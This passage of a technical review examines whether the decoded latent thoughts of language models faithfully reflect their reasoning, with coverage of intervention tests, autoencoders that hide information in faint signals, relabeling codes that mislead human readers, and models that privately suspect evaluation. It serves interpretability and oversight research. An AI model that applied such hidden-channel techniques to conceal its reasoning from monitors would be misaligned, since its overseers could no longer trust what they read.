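| One stage, with decoding loss | 35.03 | 46.33 | 8.04 | 70.00 |
| Two stages, with decoding loss | 42.46 | 49.67 | 9.78 | 81.67 |
| Written reasoning | 64.06 | 66.67 | 15.85 | 98.33 |

In the one-stage version, the decoding loss improved all four scores, but the evidence is modest. The gain on GSM8k is 14 of 1,319 questions. The SVAMP percentages are consistent with a test of 300 questions, so the six-point gain there would be 18 questions. In the two-stage version, removing the decoding loss from the first stage lowered GSM8k accuracy to 37.98% but raised SVAMP accuracy to 52.67%.

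The decoding loss also seemed to help a model that answers questions about images. The original model averaged 62.86% across six tests. After training with latent thoughts, the average fell to 61.50% without the decoding loss and rose to 63.72% with it. The model's responses also became about two-thirds shorter. In a model more than twice as large, with 7 billion weights, SELR scored only 0.11 points higher than the original.

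### The gap to written reasoning

On GSM8k, SELR's best score is more than 20 points below written reasoning's. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to length, since their written solutions take over 150 tokens and SELR uses six thoughts. When they cut off the written reasoning after six tokens and made the model answer, its accuracy fell to 10.31%.

This comparison is unfair to written reasoning, because the model had learned to answer only after a full solution. Six tokens may not complete the first equation. Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model of the same size to answer without any reasoning, and it scored 28.8%, so the interrupted model's low score is largely due to its lack of training in answering early.

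Their results also include a better comparison, with a Llama model that wrote its reasoning as bare equations. It used about 25 tokens and scored 58.4%. That is still four times as many steps as SELR takes, but far fewer than 150, and most of the gap in scores remains. SIM-CoT, which also uses latent thoughts, reached 56.1% when added to CODI, so SELR's lower score can't be due only to the use of latent thoughts.

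### How closely the decoded text matches the reference

Zhao and colleagues compared SELR's decoding with that of Heima, an earlier system that trains three separate decoders, each more than twice the size of SELR's image model. Both systems learned from solutions with three parts: a summary of the question, a caption for the image and the reasoning. GPT-4o, another language model, rated how closely the decoded text matched the reference text on a scale from 1 to 5:

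| Decoded part | Heima | SELR, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4.1 | 4.30 |
| Caption | 2.7 | 3.27 |
| Reasoning | 3.2 | 3.42 |

SELR scored higher than Heima on all three parts with a single, smaller model, and its lead was largest on the captions. On the reasoning, Heima was slightly ahead on one measure of word overlap. A score of 3 means that the texts are related but clearly differ, possibly with serious factual errors, and a 4 means that they differ only slightly. Even SELR's decoded reasoning therefore often differed noticeably from the reference.

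A close match also wouldn't show that the text describes the model's own reasoning. The reference is a correct solution from the dataset, so a decoder that always reproduced it would get a perfect rating and hide the model's mistakes.

### Agreement between the decoded text and the answer

Zhao and colleagues examined faithfulness more directly by having GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's answer. In the best version, the average rating was 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as evidence that the decoded text reflects real reasoning.

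The gap could easily arise without any such connection. Suppose the decoder always wrote a correct solution, regardless of how the model reached its answer. The text would agree with every correct answer and disagree with every wrong one, so the scores would be 1 and 0. If the decoder reported the model's reasoning accurately, the text would lead to the answer the model gave, right or wrong, and both scores would be high. The low score for wrong answers is therefore a reason to doubt the decoded text, particularly since explaining mistakes is one of the main reasons to decode a model's reasoning.

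Question difficulty could also make the scores rise and fall together, even if neither the text nor the information behind it affects the answer. On an easy question, the model may answer correctly and also store enough information for a good written solution, even if it computes the answer some other way. On a hard question, it may fail at both independently.

SELR also scored higher than Heima on agreement in MathVista, a set of visual math problems (0.21 versus 0.17). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to using one model for both answering and decoding. Sharing weights makes it easier for the decoding half to interpret the thoughts, but it doesn't force the answering half to use the same information. Part of the lead may also come from accuracy, since SELR answered more of these questions correctly and agreement tends to be higher for correct answers.

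In one of the paper's examples, the decoded thoughts do not match the model's answer. Tom sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The model has to work out how long the return takes. Its thoughts decode to 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but it answers 2.

The thoughts may have contained the full solution, which the model then failed to use. Or they may have contained only the four numbers and some indication of what to do with them, and the model solved the problem while decoding. Writing the solution out lets the model compute each step in turn, which it had no chance to do when it answered directly. In that case, the decoded reasoning could be better than the reasoning the model had actually done. Comparing the accuracy of the decoded results with that of the direct answers over a whole test would help to distinguish the two explanations, because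 a decoder that only reports the model's reasoning should not be more accurate than the model.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that "self-explainable" should mean that the thoughts can be decoded and show some signs of faithfulness, not that the reasoning is fully transparent.

Decoded text can still help detect certain behavior. Ferreira and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a user's guess at the answer, and tried to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer. They first trained the models to rely on such hints, because the released CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't on GSM8k. On math problems, a language model trained to read the decoded thoughts and spot reliance on hints did about as well as a probe on the hidden states where the tested model writes its answer. On commonsense questions it did worse. A math answer that comes from a hint often doesn't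 match the calculation, whereas many different explanations can support the same commonsense answer. The probe was more dependable for both kinds of question.

### Thoughts from a fixed vocabulary

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, start from the decoder and build the thoughts to suit it. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, converts written solutions into images of text and compresses each image into a short series of vectors, using a network designed for reading documents. It then replaces each vector *h* with the closest entry in a codebook of 10,000 vectors:

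$$\arg\min_j\lVert h+\varepsilon-c_j\rVert$$

Here *cⱼ* is the *j*-th entry, and ε is random noise that helps the system use more of the codebook. A decoder learns to recover the written solution from the chosen entries, and its reconstruction loss helps shape the codebook.

The researchers then add the 10,000 entries to a language model's vocabulary as new tokens. The model learns to produce them before its answer, the same way it learns to produce words. The decoder continues to train on the tokens during this stage, but its loss does not affect the language model.

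In the final stage, training rewards the model for correct answers and for its decoded thoughts. The reward for the thoughts is computed by having a separate language model try to solve the problem from the question and the decoded text. Adding this reward raised GSM8k accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3% for a model with 4 billion weights. The model used about 6.5 latent tokens per question, while written reasoning took 127 tokens and reached 81.2% accuracy.

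The added reward favors text that helps another model find the right answer, even if the text doesn't describe how the first model found its own. The second model also has the question, so it may sometimes solve the problem without the text. When the first model makes a mistake, it can still receive this reward if its thoughts decode to a correct solution, as in Tom's sailing problem.

This decoder writes sentences, whereas the math versions of SIM-CoT and SELR produce bare equations, and the sentences contain errors. In a problem about Eliza's wages, the decoded solution is about someone called Ethan. It correctly computes 40 × 10 = 400 for regular hours and 5 × 12 = 60 for overtime, but also includes the phrase "extra comic pays". In another problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the decoded text has him running 180 miles in one sprint.

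Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential because the calculations lead to the right answers. Names have no effect on the arithmetic, so storing them would do little to help the model, and the decoder supplies a plausible name instead. But the text about James gets more than the unit wrong. It multiplies correctly to get 180 but gives this as the distance of one sprint, when it is the distance of three. A reader without the original question could not tell which details came from the latent tokens and which the decoder had made up. A decoder that writes only equations avoids these visible errors but leaves out what the numbers stand for.

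## Tests of whether decoded reasoning steps are used

SIM-CoT, SELR and Discrete Latent Reasoning train latent thoughts that a decoder can turn into text, but their models might answer from the question alone. Researchers can test this by changing the thoughts and checking whether the answer changes. The results vary with the task, the training method and the kind of change.

### Swapping and deleting thoughts

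Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, set two requirements for a model that reasons in latent thoughts. The answer must depend on the thoughts, and the thoughts must contain valid reasoning for the problem at hand. If *x* is the question, *z* the thoughts and *p* the model's probabilities for each answer, a model meets the dependence requirement when

$$p(\cdot\mid x,z)\neq p(\cdot\mid x,\varnothing)$$

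where ∅ means that the thoughts are missing. It meets the reasoning requirement when a fixed decoder, given only *z*, writes a correct solution to *x*.

The researchers tested two systems that learn from images of written solutions. Discrete Latent Reasoning picks its thoughts from a fixed codebook. Render-of-Thought uses continuous vectors and trains them to match the visual features of the image. On 300 GSM8k problems, the researchers replaced each problem's thoughts with another problem's, with one fixed sequence, or with random vectors of the same length, or deleted them. They also tried keeping the thoughts and hiding the question when the model answered. These are the accuracies in percent:

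| Change | Discrete Latent Reasoning | Render-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 43 |
| Another problem's thoughts | 53 | 42 |
| The same thoughts for every problem | 53 | 43 |
| Random thoughts | 52 | 1 |
| No thoughts | 51 | 1 |
| Question hidden | 1 | 2 |

Discrete Latent Reasoning gets its answers almost entirely from the question and hardly uses its thoughts, even though they contain decodable reasoning steps. A decoder applied to the thoughts recovered 53% of the arithmetic steps in a problem's reference solution, compared with 13% when the researchers checked the same decoded text against another problem's solution.

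Learning to produce the thoughts still seems to have made the model better at answering without them. A model of the same size that learned to answer directly scored 26.2% on the full test set, about half of what Discrete Latent Reasoning scored with its thoughts deleted. However, Wei, Jiang and colleagues tested their own reproduction of the system, which lacked the final stage of reinforcement learning, and combined its thoughts into six vectors for these tests. The original may behave somewhat differently.

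Deleting Render-of-Thought's thoughts lowered its score by 42 points, but replacing them with thoughts from another problem made no difference. The decoder also recovered only 1% of the steps from the thoughts. The model has probably learned to answer only when those positions contain familiar vectors. Deleting the thoughts is therefore a poor test, by itself, of whether the model uses their content.

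For the same reason, a model could meet both requirements without using its decoded reasoning. Its accuracy might depend on having familiar vectors in the thought positions, even if the readable solution stored there has no effect on the answer. Swapping thoughts between problems is a better test, because a model that uses their content should then get most answers wrong. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports similar tests on four models that answer questions about images. For every model, at least one kind of uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged.

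### Why the joint loss allows unused content

Wei, Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss that such systems share. Apart from details, it has the form

$$-\log p(a\mid x,z)+\lambda\,U(z,s)$$

where *a* is the correct answer, *s* the written solution and *U* the error in recovering the solution, or features of it, from the thoughts. The second term makes the thoughts decodable. The first rewards a correct answer, but the model can produce one from *x* alone.

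Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in 3 boxes of 4 plus 5 loose ones. The model could store 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 5 = 17 in its thoughts, then ignore them and work out 17 again from the question. Its loss would be the same as if it had read 17 from the thoughts. If the answer doesn't depend on the thoughts, the first term has no gradient with respect to them, so it doesn't train the model to use them. Raising λ only makes the unused solution easier to decode. The XOR network with a spare unit had the same flaw, since its decoder could recover a bit that the task head ignored.

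The argument also applies to SIM-CoT and SELR, since their models receive the question too. But the loss allows this shortcut without requiring it. The model computes its thoughts from the question, so they add no information about the problem, but they can save computation. A model that can solve a problem in one pass gains nothing from using them, while one that can't may learn to build on the intermediate results. We should therefore expect models to use their thoughts more on harder problems.

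### Answering without the question

The repair that Wei, Jiang and colleagues propose, also called CALR, makes the thoughts the only source of information about the problem. They first compress images of written solutions into 32 vectors each. An adapted copy of the language model, the reader, learns to give the answer and write out the solution from these vectors without the question. The researchers then freeze the reader and train the model to produce 32 thoughts from the question, using the loss

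$$-\log r(a\mid z)-\eta\log r(s\mid z)-\lambda\log q(s\mid z)$$

where *r* is the reader, *q* is a separate frozen decoder and η is another weight. None of the three terms includes *x*. A reader that ignored the thoughts would have to give the same answer to every problem, so the model can lower this loss only by putting useful information into them.

In the main version, the model also learns to produce the answer itself from both the question and the thoughts. The researchers hide the question from the answering part for some of the training and keep the frozen reader's loss throughout.

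On GSM8k, the model scored 63.8%, compared with 37.8% for Render-of-Thought with the same language model and number of thoughts. Discrete Latent Reasoning scored 48.0% before reinforcement learning and almost as high as CALR afterward. Both CALR and Discrete Latent Reasoning still scored well below written reasoning.

The frozen reader accounts for only part of the 26-point gain over Render-of-Thought. When the model produced all 32 thoughts at once, it scored 39.7% without the reader, 46.8% with it, and 52.2% when the researchers also hid the question part of the time. The rest of the gain came from another round of training, in which the model produced its thoughts in four blocks of eight, each building on the blocks before it.

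CALR also did much better on the tests that the other two systems had failed. Its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 1.4% when it was given the right question but another problem's thoughts. It scored 61.9% with its own thoughts and no question. The decoder recovered 74% of the steps in the problem's reference solution and 7% of the steps in another problem's solution.

These results don't yet show that the model uses the decoded steps. The model could compute the answer some other way and store it next to a readable solution, and the part that produces the output could copy the stored answer. Swapping all the thoughts would replace the stored answer too, so accuracy would still collapse.

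Wei, Jiang and colleagues ruled this out with a more precise intervention. They paired problems that have the same final answer but a different first result. In the pencil problem, the first result is 12 and the answer is 17. Its partner might be a problem about 2 boxes of 5 pencils plus 7 loose ones, where the first result is 10 and the answer is also 17. While the model worked on the first problem, they replaced its second block of thoughts with the partner's and let it produce the last two blocks again. If the model uses the first result, it should add 5 to 10 and get 15, which isn't the answer to either problem.

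The frozen reader gave this new answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another, although it received the original second block along with the new later ones. When the researchers replaced the second block only in the reader's input, without regenerating the later blocks, the reader gave the new answer in 0.8% of cases. The model therefore continued the calculation in its later thoughts, and the reader took the result from them. A block from a problem with the same first result but a different final answer did no more harm than restoring the original block. This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate result, at least in problems simple enough to pair in this way.

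### Coconut and CODI

Researchers have run more interventions on Coconut and CODI than on any other latent-reasoning models. Neither uses a decoder for each step to train its thoughts, but researchers have often read intermediate results from those thoughts through the model's output layer.

Aswal and colleagues tested whether these readings show how the models reason. Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut seemed to search several paths at once on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a route through a graph. Early thoughts gave some probability to several nodes, and later thoughts gave increasingly more to the nodes leading to the target. Aswal and colleagues trained a control the same way as Coconut, but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the hidden states that Coconut feeds back. The control showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, the control's decoded tokens matched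 correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

The feedback of hidden states therefore can't be what produces these patterns. But the control still computes something at each of its extra positions and can pass the results on, so its decoded content might be part of a real calculation. To find out whether the models need their thoughts, Aswal and colleagues removed them. These are the accuracies in percent for models based on GPT-2:

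| Model | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

Coconut doesn't need its thoughts for the puzzles but depends on them heavily for arithmetic, as we would expect if the puzzles are easy enough to solve in one pass. The model in the last row did better on arithmetic without its thoughts. Its training mixed in examples from other stages, some of which have written steps, so without them it may have gone back to writing out its reasoning. Cui and colleagues saw this in a similar variant of Coconut when they reduced the number of thoughts.

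Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also found that Coconut and CODI rarely need their latent thoughts to solve logic puzzles. They then trained models that could answer directly, with latent thoughts, or with written reasoning. On two sets of puzzles, direct answers scored within 0.4 points of answers given after latent thoughts. Coconut's advantage on ProsQA over models trained only on answers therefore probably comes from training on written solutions. Even on arithmetic, latent thoughts beat direct answers by more than a point in only one of four models.

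Dilgren and Wiegreffe are more optimistic that the thoughts can be decoded when a model does need them. They searched the ten most likely tokens at each thought for a complete reference solution, with every number appearing before the results that depend on it. On arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, they found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. They found one less often when the answer was wrong, and take this as evidence that the models often follow the expected solution. They also developed a method that doesn't need a reference solution. It changes the question and checks whether the decoded tokens change as they should. This shows that the decoded values depend on the question, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to reach its answer.

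Removing a model's thoughts tests only whether it needs them, since it might use them when they are present and use another method when they aren't. Aswal and colleagues therefore gave models the wrong question, replaced the resulting thoughts with those from the right question, and measured how much of the original output returned. On the puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered almost none of it. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more of Coconut's and CODI's output than restoring the question did.

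Aswal and colleagues also located the directions within each thought that affect the loss most. Removing these directions didn't reduce accuracy on the puzzles, but amplifying them changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree. However, some of these edits made the directions up to 100 times as strong, so they show that thoughts can change the answer, but not how much they normally affect it.

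Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also found that the influence of latent thoughts varies. They set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI. On arithmetic, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models, and some thoughts affected the answers more than others. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the thoughts of Coconut-style models as faithful encodings of reasoning steps. Their main evidence is that a linear map can predict the hidden states of written steps from the thoughts. This shows only that the steps can be decoded from the thoughts. Their interventions suggest that the models use the thoughts much less than written reasoning. Replacing all of a problem's thoughts with another problem's changed 2.5%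 of answers, compared with 95% when they replaced written reasoning. Small edits to an early thought changed up to 24.1% of answers, but the researchers had computed those edits to make the correct answer more likely. Adversarial examples work in a similar way, so the success of these edits doesn't show that the model normally uses the content a decoder finds.

In at least one case, a model used the decoded value. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested a model on short sequential problems whose answer depends on an intermediate value and the last input. The researchers paired problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, then copied hidden states from one to the other. Copying the state at the first thought switched the model's answer to that of the problem the state came from in 80.1% of cases, and copying it at the second thought did so in 71.5%.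 At the fifth thought, the rate was 0.5%, so the model had already used the value by then. Copying the state at the marker just before the first thought had the largest effect, 90.1%, which suggests that the model had computed much of the intermediate value before it began its latent reasoning.

These findings may not hold for SIM-CoT or SELR. A decoder that must recover each step could make the thoughts more useful to the model as well as to people, or it could fill them with content that the model doesn't use.

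### Noise in SIM-CoT's thoughts

Cui and colleagues intervened on SIM-CoT itself, in the version based on CODI. After the model had produced its thoughts, they added random noise about a hundred times as large as the thoughts and let the model answer. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Language model | Method | GSM8k | With noise | ProsQA | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
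| Llama, 1 billion weights | SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 43.6 | 8.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-2 | SIM-CoT | 42.2 | 7.1 | 80.6 | 75.6 |

With Llama, CODI's accuracy on GSM8k under noise was close to that of a model trained to answer without reasoning. SIM-CoT lost much more accuracy, and Cui and colleagues conclude that training with a step decoder reduces shortcuts without eliminating them. The evidence that it reduces them is weaker with GPT-2, where both methods lost most of their accuracy. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT's accuracy hardly depended on its thoughts with either language model.

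The noise test also can't show whether a model uses the content of its thoughts or only needs them to be present. Render-of-Thought failed with random thoughts even though the content of its own thoughts made no difference, and SIM-CoT could also be sensitive to unfamiliar vectors. To settle the question, researchers could swap SIM-CoT's thoughts between problems, then change a single step that its decoder reads and check whether the answer changes to match.

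### Editing one number in a problem

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* describes a more informative test on FLaRe, a model that refines random noise into a thought, which its own decoder can write out as equations. The researchers changed one number in each problem and recalculated the answer. In one problem, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The solution is 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. If Ann is 8 instead, the results are 16 and 19.

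The researchers ran the model on the edited problem, saved its thought and inserted it when the model answered the original. An answer of 19 follows the thought, and 21 follows the question. They used 824 such pairs. Because the model often gets the edited problem wrong, they also counted only the pairs in which it had solved both versions by itself. The table shows how often the answer followed the thought, in percent:

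| Model | All pairs | Both versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| FLaRe, first stage of training | 39.7 | 91.4 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3 | 76.1 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 68.4 |
| Coconut | 7.3 | 19.2 |

When FLaRe had solved both versions, it nearly always followed the thought after the first stage of training, but less often after the second. The second stage trained the model to answer new questions correctly with the question visible. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1% but also made the model rely more on the question, which is the kind of shortcut that the joint loss allows. When the model was given a thought from an unrelated problem, its accuracy was 5.9% after the first stage and 21.6% after the second.

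The researchers also checked whether the decoded steps and the answer changed together, using pairs in which the edit changed an intermediate value. They decoded FLaRe's thoughts with its decoder and the other models' through their output layers:

| Model | Decoded thought shows edited values | Answer follows thought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
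| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

Coconut's thoughts often showed the edited values, but its answer rarely followed them. CODI's answer often followed a thought even when decoding it with the output layer didn't show those values, so CODI was using information that this decoding method missed. Decoded values and answers matched better in FLaRe, whose answer followed the thought half of the time when the decoded thought showed the edited values, compared with about 19% when it didn't.

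Even in FLaRe, the test doesn't show that the model calculates with the decoded steps. The inserted thought contains the final result, 19, as well as the 16 that leads to it, so the model could copy the 19. The CALR experiment with paired problems avoided this, because neither problem's thoughts contained the answer the researchers were looking for.

FLaRe also compares the accuracy of the decoded solutions with that of the model's own answers, which the study of SELR did not do. After the first stage, 61.3% of the decoded solutions ended in the right answer, compared with 55.3% of the model's answers. The decoder didn't have the question, so the thoughts must have contained most of what it needed. But it writes a solution one token at a time, and the researchers note that it can turn a slightly faulty thought into a well-formed solution. The second stage, which trained the model to make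 better use of its thoughts, narrowed the gap to 3.5 points, so the model had probably also been failing to use some good thoughts correctly. In either case, someone reading the decoded text would see a correct solution to a problem that the model got wrong.

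## Autoencoders whose code is meant to be readable

In the latent-reasoning models, a decoder produced the readable text, and the model could compute its answer without using the content of that text. In an autoencoder, the code (the layer between the encoder and decoder) can itself be something people can read, such as a map or an English description. The decoder has to use this code because it receives nothing else, so an accurate reconstruction proves that the code contains the information. That information may not be in the part people read, though. A map can hold data in variations too faint to see, and a sentence can hold data in its choice of synonyms.

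### One bit hidden behind another

Cunningham described a small demonstration on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in which an autoencoder has to pass 2*N* random bits through *N* numbers. One loss penalizes errors in reconstructing all 2*N* bits. A second loss pulls the *N* numbers toward the first *N* bits, so that a person can read those bits from the code. The autoencoder learned to keep each number close to its assigned bit and to transmit the other *N* bits through small deviations from those values.

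With *N* = 1, there are two bits, *a* and *b*, and a single number, which should equal *a*. Two possible codes are:

| *a* | *b* | Plain code | Code with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |

With the plain code, the decoder gets no information about *b*, so its best output for *b* is 0.5. Its squared error is 0 on *a* and 0.25 on *b*, or 0.125 on average. With the other code, the decoder rounds the number to get *a*, then checks whether the number was above or below the rounded value to get *b*. The reconstruction is perfect, and the second loss is 0.01², or 0.0001. The total loss is 1,250 times smaller, although a person would read both 0.99 and 1.01 as 1 and miss *b*.

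A heavier penalty on deviations hardly helps. If the penalty is weighted 100 times as heavily, deviations of 0.001 are penalized as much as deviations of 0.01 were before, and the decoder only has to become more sensitive. Adding random noise to the code would limit how small useful deviations can be, because the decoder can't detect deviations much smaller than the noise.

Cunningham's remedy relies on the deviations being arbitrary, so that another autoencoder might signal *b* = 1 with 0.99 instead of 1.01. Cunningham trained eight autoencoders separately, froze their decoders, and trained a new encoder whose output went to one of those decoders, chosen at random for each batch. All the decoders read the assigned bits in the same way, so the new encoder can transmit those. But if half the decoders read 1.01 as *b* = 1 and the other half read it as *b* = 0, the encoder cannot convey *b*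 to all of them with any number.

The new encoder quickly learned to transmit the assigned bits and mostly failed to transmit the others. Cunningham found it strange that the error on the others was even higher than if the decoders had always output 0.5. The case of *N* = 1 suggests that this happens because a frozen decoder responds to a tiny deviation with an output close to 0 or 1. If half of these outputs are wrong, the average squared error is about 0.5 instead of 0.25. Cunningham did not see this excess error when retraining the decoders, which could learn to output 0.5.

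The method also worked when the second loss applied to fewer than one example in 50. But it fails if the autoencoders settle on the same hidden code. For example, if seven of the eight decoders took 1.01 to mean *b* = 1, the new encoder could transmit *b* to those seven. Cunningham lists this risk as a drawback, along with the need to train several autoencoders and the fact that some configurations didn't work. In this experiment, stopping the training early would also have kept the extra bits out, since the autoencoders learned the assigned bits first.

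### A photograph hidden in a map

The same thing happened without anyone planning it in CycleGAN, the image-translation method that added tumors to brain scans. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turns photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators reward realistic output, and the reconstruction loss is

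$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert+\lVert F(G(y))-y\rVert$$

where *x* is a photograph and *y* is a map. The first term makes *F* and *G* an autoencoder for photographs, with a map as its code.

The rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals, including details that the maps did not appear to show. One photograph had black dots on a white roof. The map showed the area as solid gray, yet *G* put the dots back in the right places. When the researchers increased the local contrast of the maps, fine patterns appeared in areas that had looked empty.

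Adding random noise to a map changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much at a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels (out of 256) as at higher ones. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels had little effect. *G* therefore rebuilt the photograph mostly from faint differences between neighboring pixels, not from the roads and buildings that people see.

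Chu and colleagues compare this signal to an adversarial example. They could invisibly change almost any map to make *G* produce whatever photograph they chose, and the change needed became smaller as training went on. Training made *G* more sensitive to the signal from *F*, whereas ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network that training has not prepared for them.

The researchers attributed the problem to photographs containing more detail than maps. Many photographs, with different trees and roof colors, correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild a particular one. They proposed adding a fourth channel to the map images to hold the extra information, but left testing this to future work. Such a channel could keep that information out of the visible map, though people might not be able to read the channel itself.

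The experiments show that *G* relied on the hidden signal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) goes beyond this evidence when it presents the case as a loophole that let the network avoid learning the intended translation. *F* still produced realistic maps, and Chu and colleagues did not measure their accuracy.

### Hidden states described in English

A natural language autoencoder uses English text as its code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic to examine the company's Claude language models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A verbalizer writes a description of one hidden state from the model under study, and a reconstructor tries to reproduce the hidden state from the description alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study.

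In the first stage of training, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They also recorded the hidden state of the model under study at the same point. The verbalizer learned to write the list from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the list.

The second stage uses no reference descriptions. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of a hidden state *h* and receives the reward

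$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

where *R* is the reconstructor and all hidden states are scaled to length 1. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it learned in the first stage. The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

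$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always producing the average hidden state *h̄*, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the second reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The model under study stays frozen, so this training can improve the decoder but can't make the model's hidden states easier to decode. SIM-CoT and SELR, by contrast, also train the model that produces the hidden states. An advantage of freezing is that the descriptions apply to the model people actually use rather than to a retrained copy.

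Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction loss does not require the text to be readable or related to the hidden state's content. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To look for hidden codes in the finished systems, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. This test resembles adding noise to CycleGAN's maps, but here the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must have been in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

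### What the descriptions revealed

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state. The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings.

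An edit that mentions a mouse might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model in the same way, it gave more odd answers than when they steered it in a random direction. This is fairly good evidence that the edited content affects the answer, although the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear with the public version of the model.

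The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Anthropic also uses the method to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never expressed it in writing. The descriptions indicated it in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

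The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had been given, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across several descriptions and checking them by other means.

### Whether the words have their ordinary meaning

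Suppose the verbalizer swapped "north" and "south" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using it. The reconstruction would be exactly as good, but a person would be misled every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any reversible relabeling σ. If *V* is the verbalizer, then

$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

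so the relabeled pair has the same reconstruction score as the original. No score of this kind, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. The first stage of training and the penalty on unusual wording make a wholesale relabeling unlikely, but the reconstruction score contributes nothing to that.

The first stage greatly affects how plausible a system's claims are. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one system from implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained system, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normally trained system.

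Private codes can also arise without a deliberately bad start. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small systems on artificial texts whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on words that were false. Changing one of these words affected its reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases, compared with 8% to 23% for a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. The new reconstructor still used true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at using descriptions. As in Cunningham's experiment, a decoder from outside the pair could not interpret the private code.

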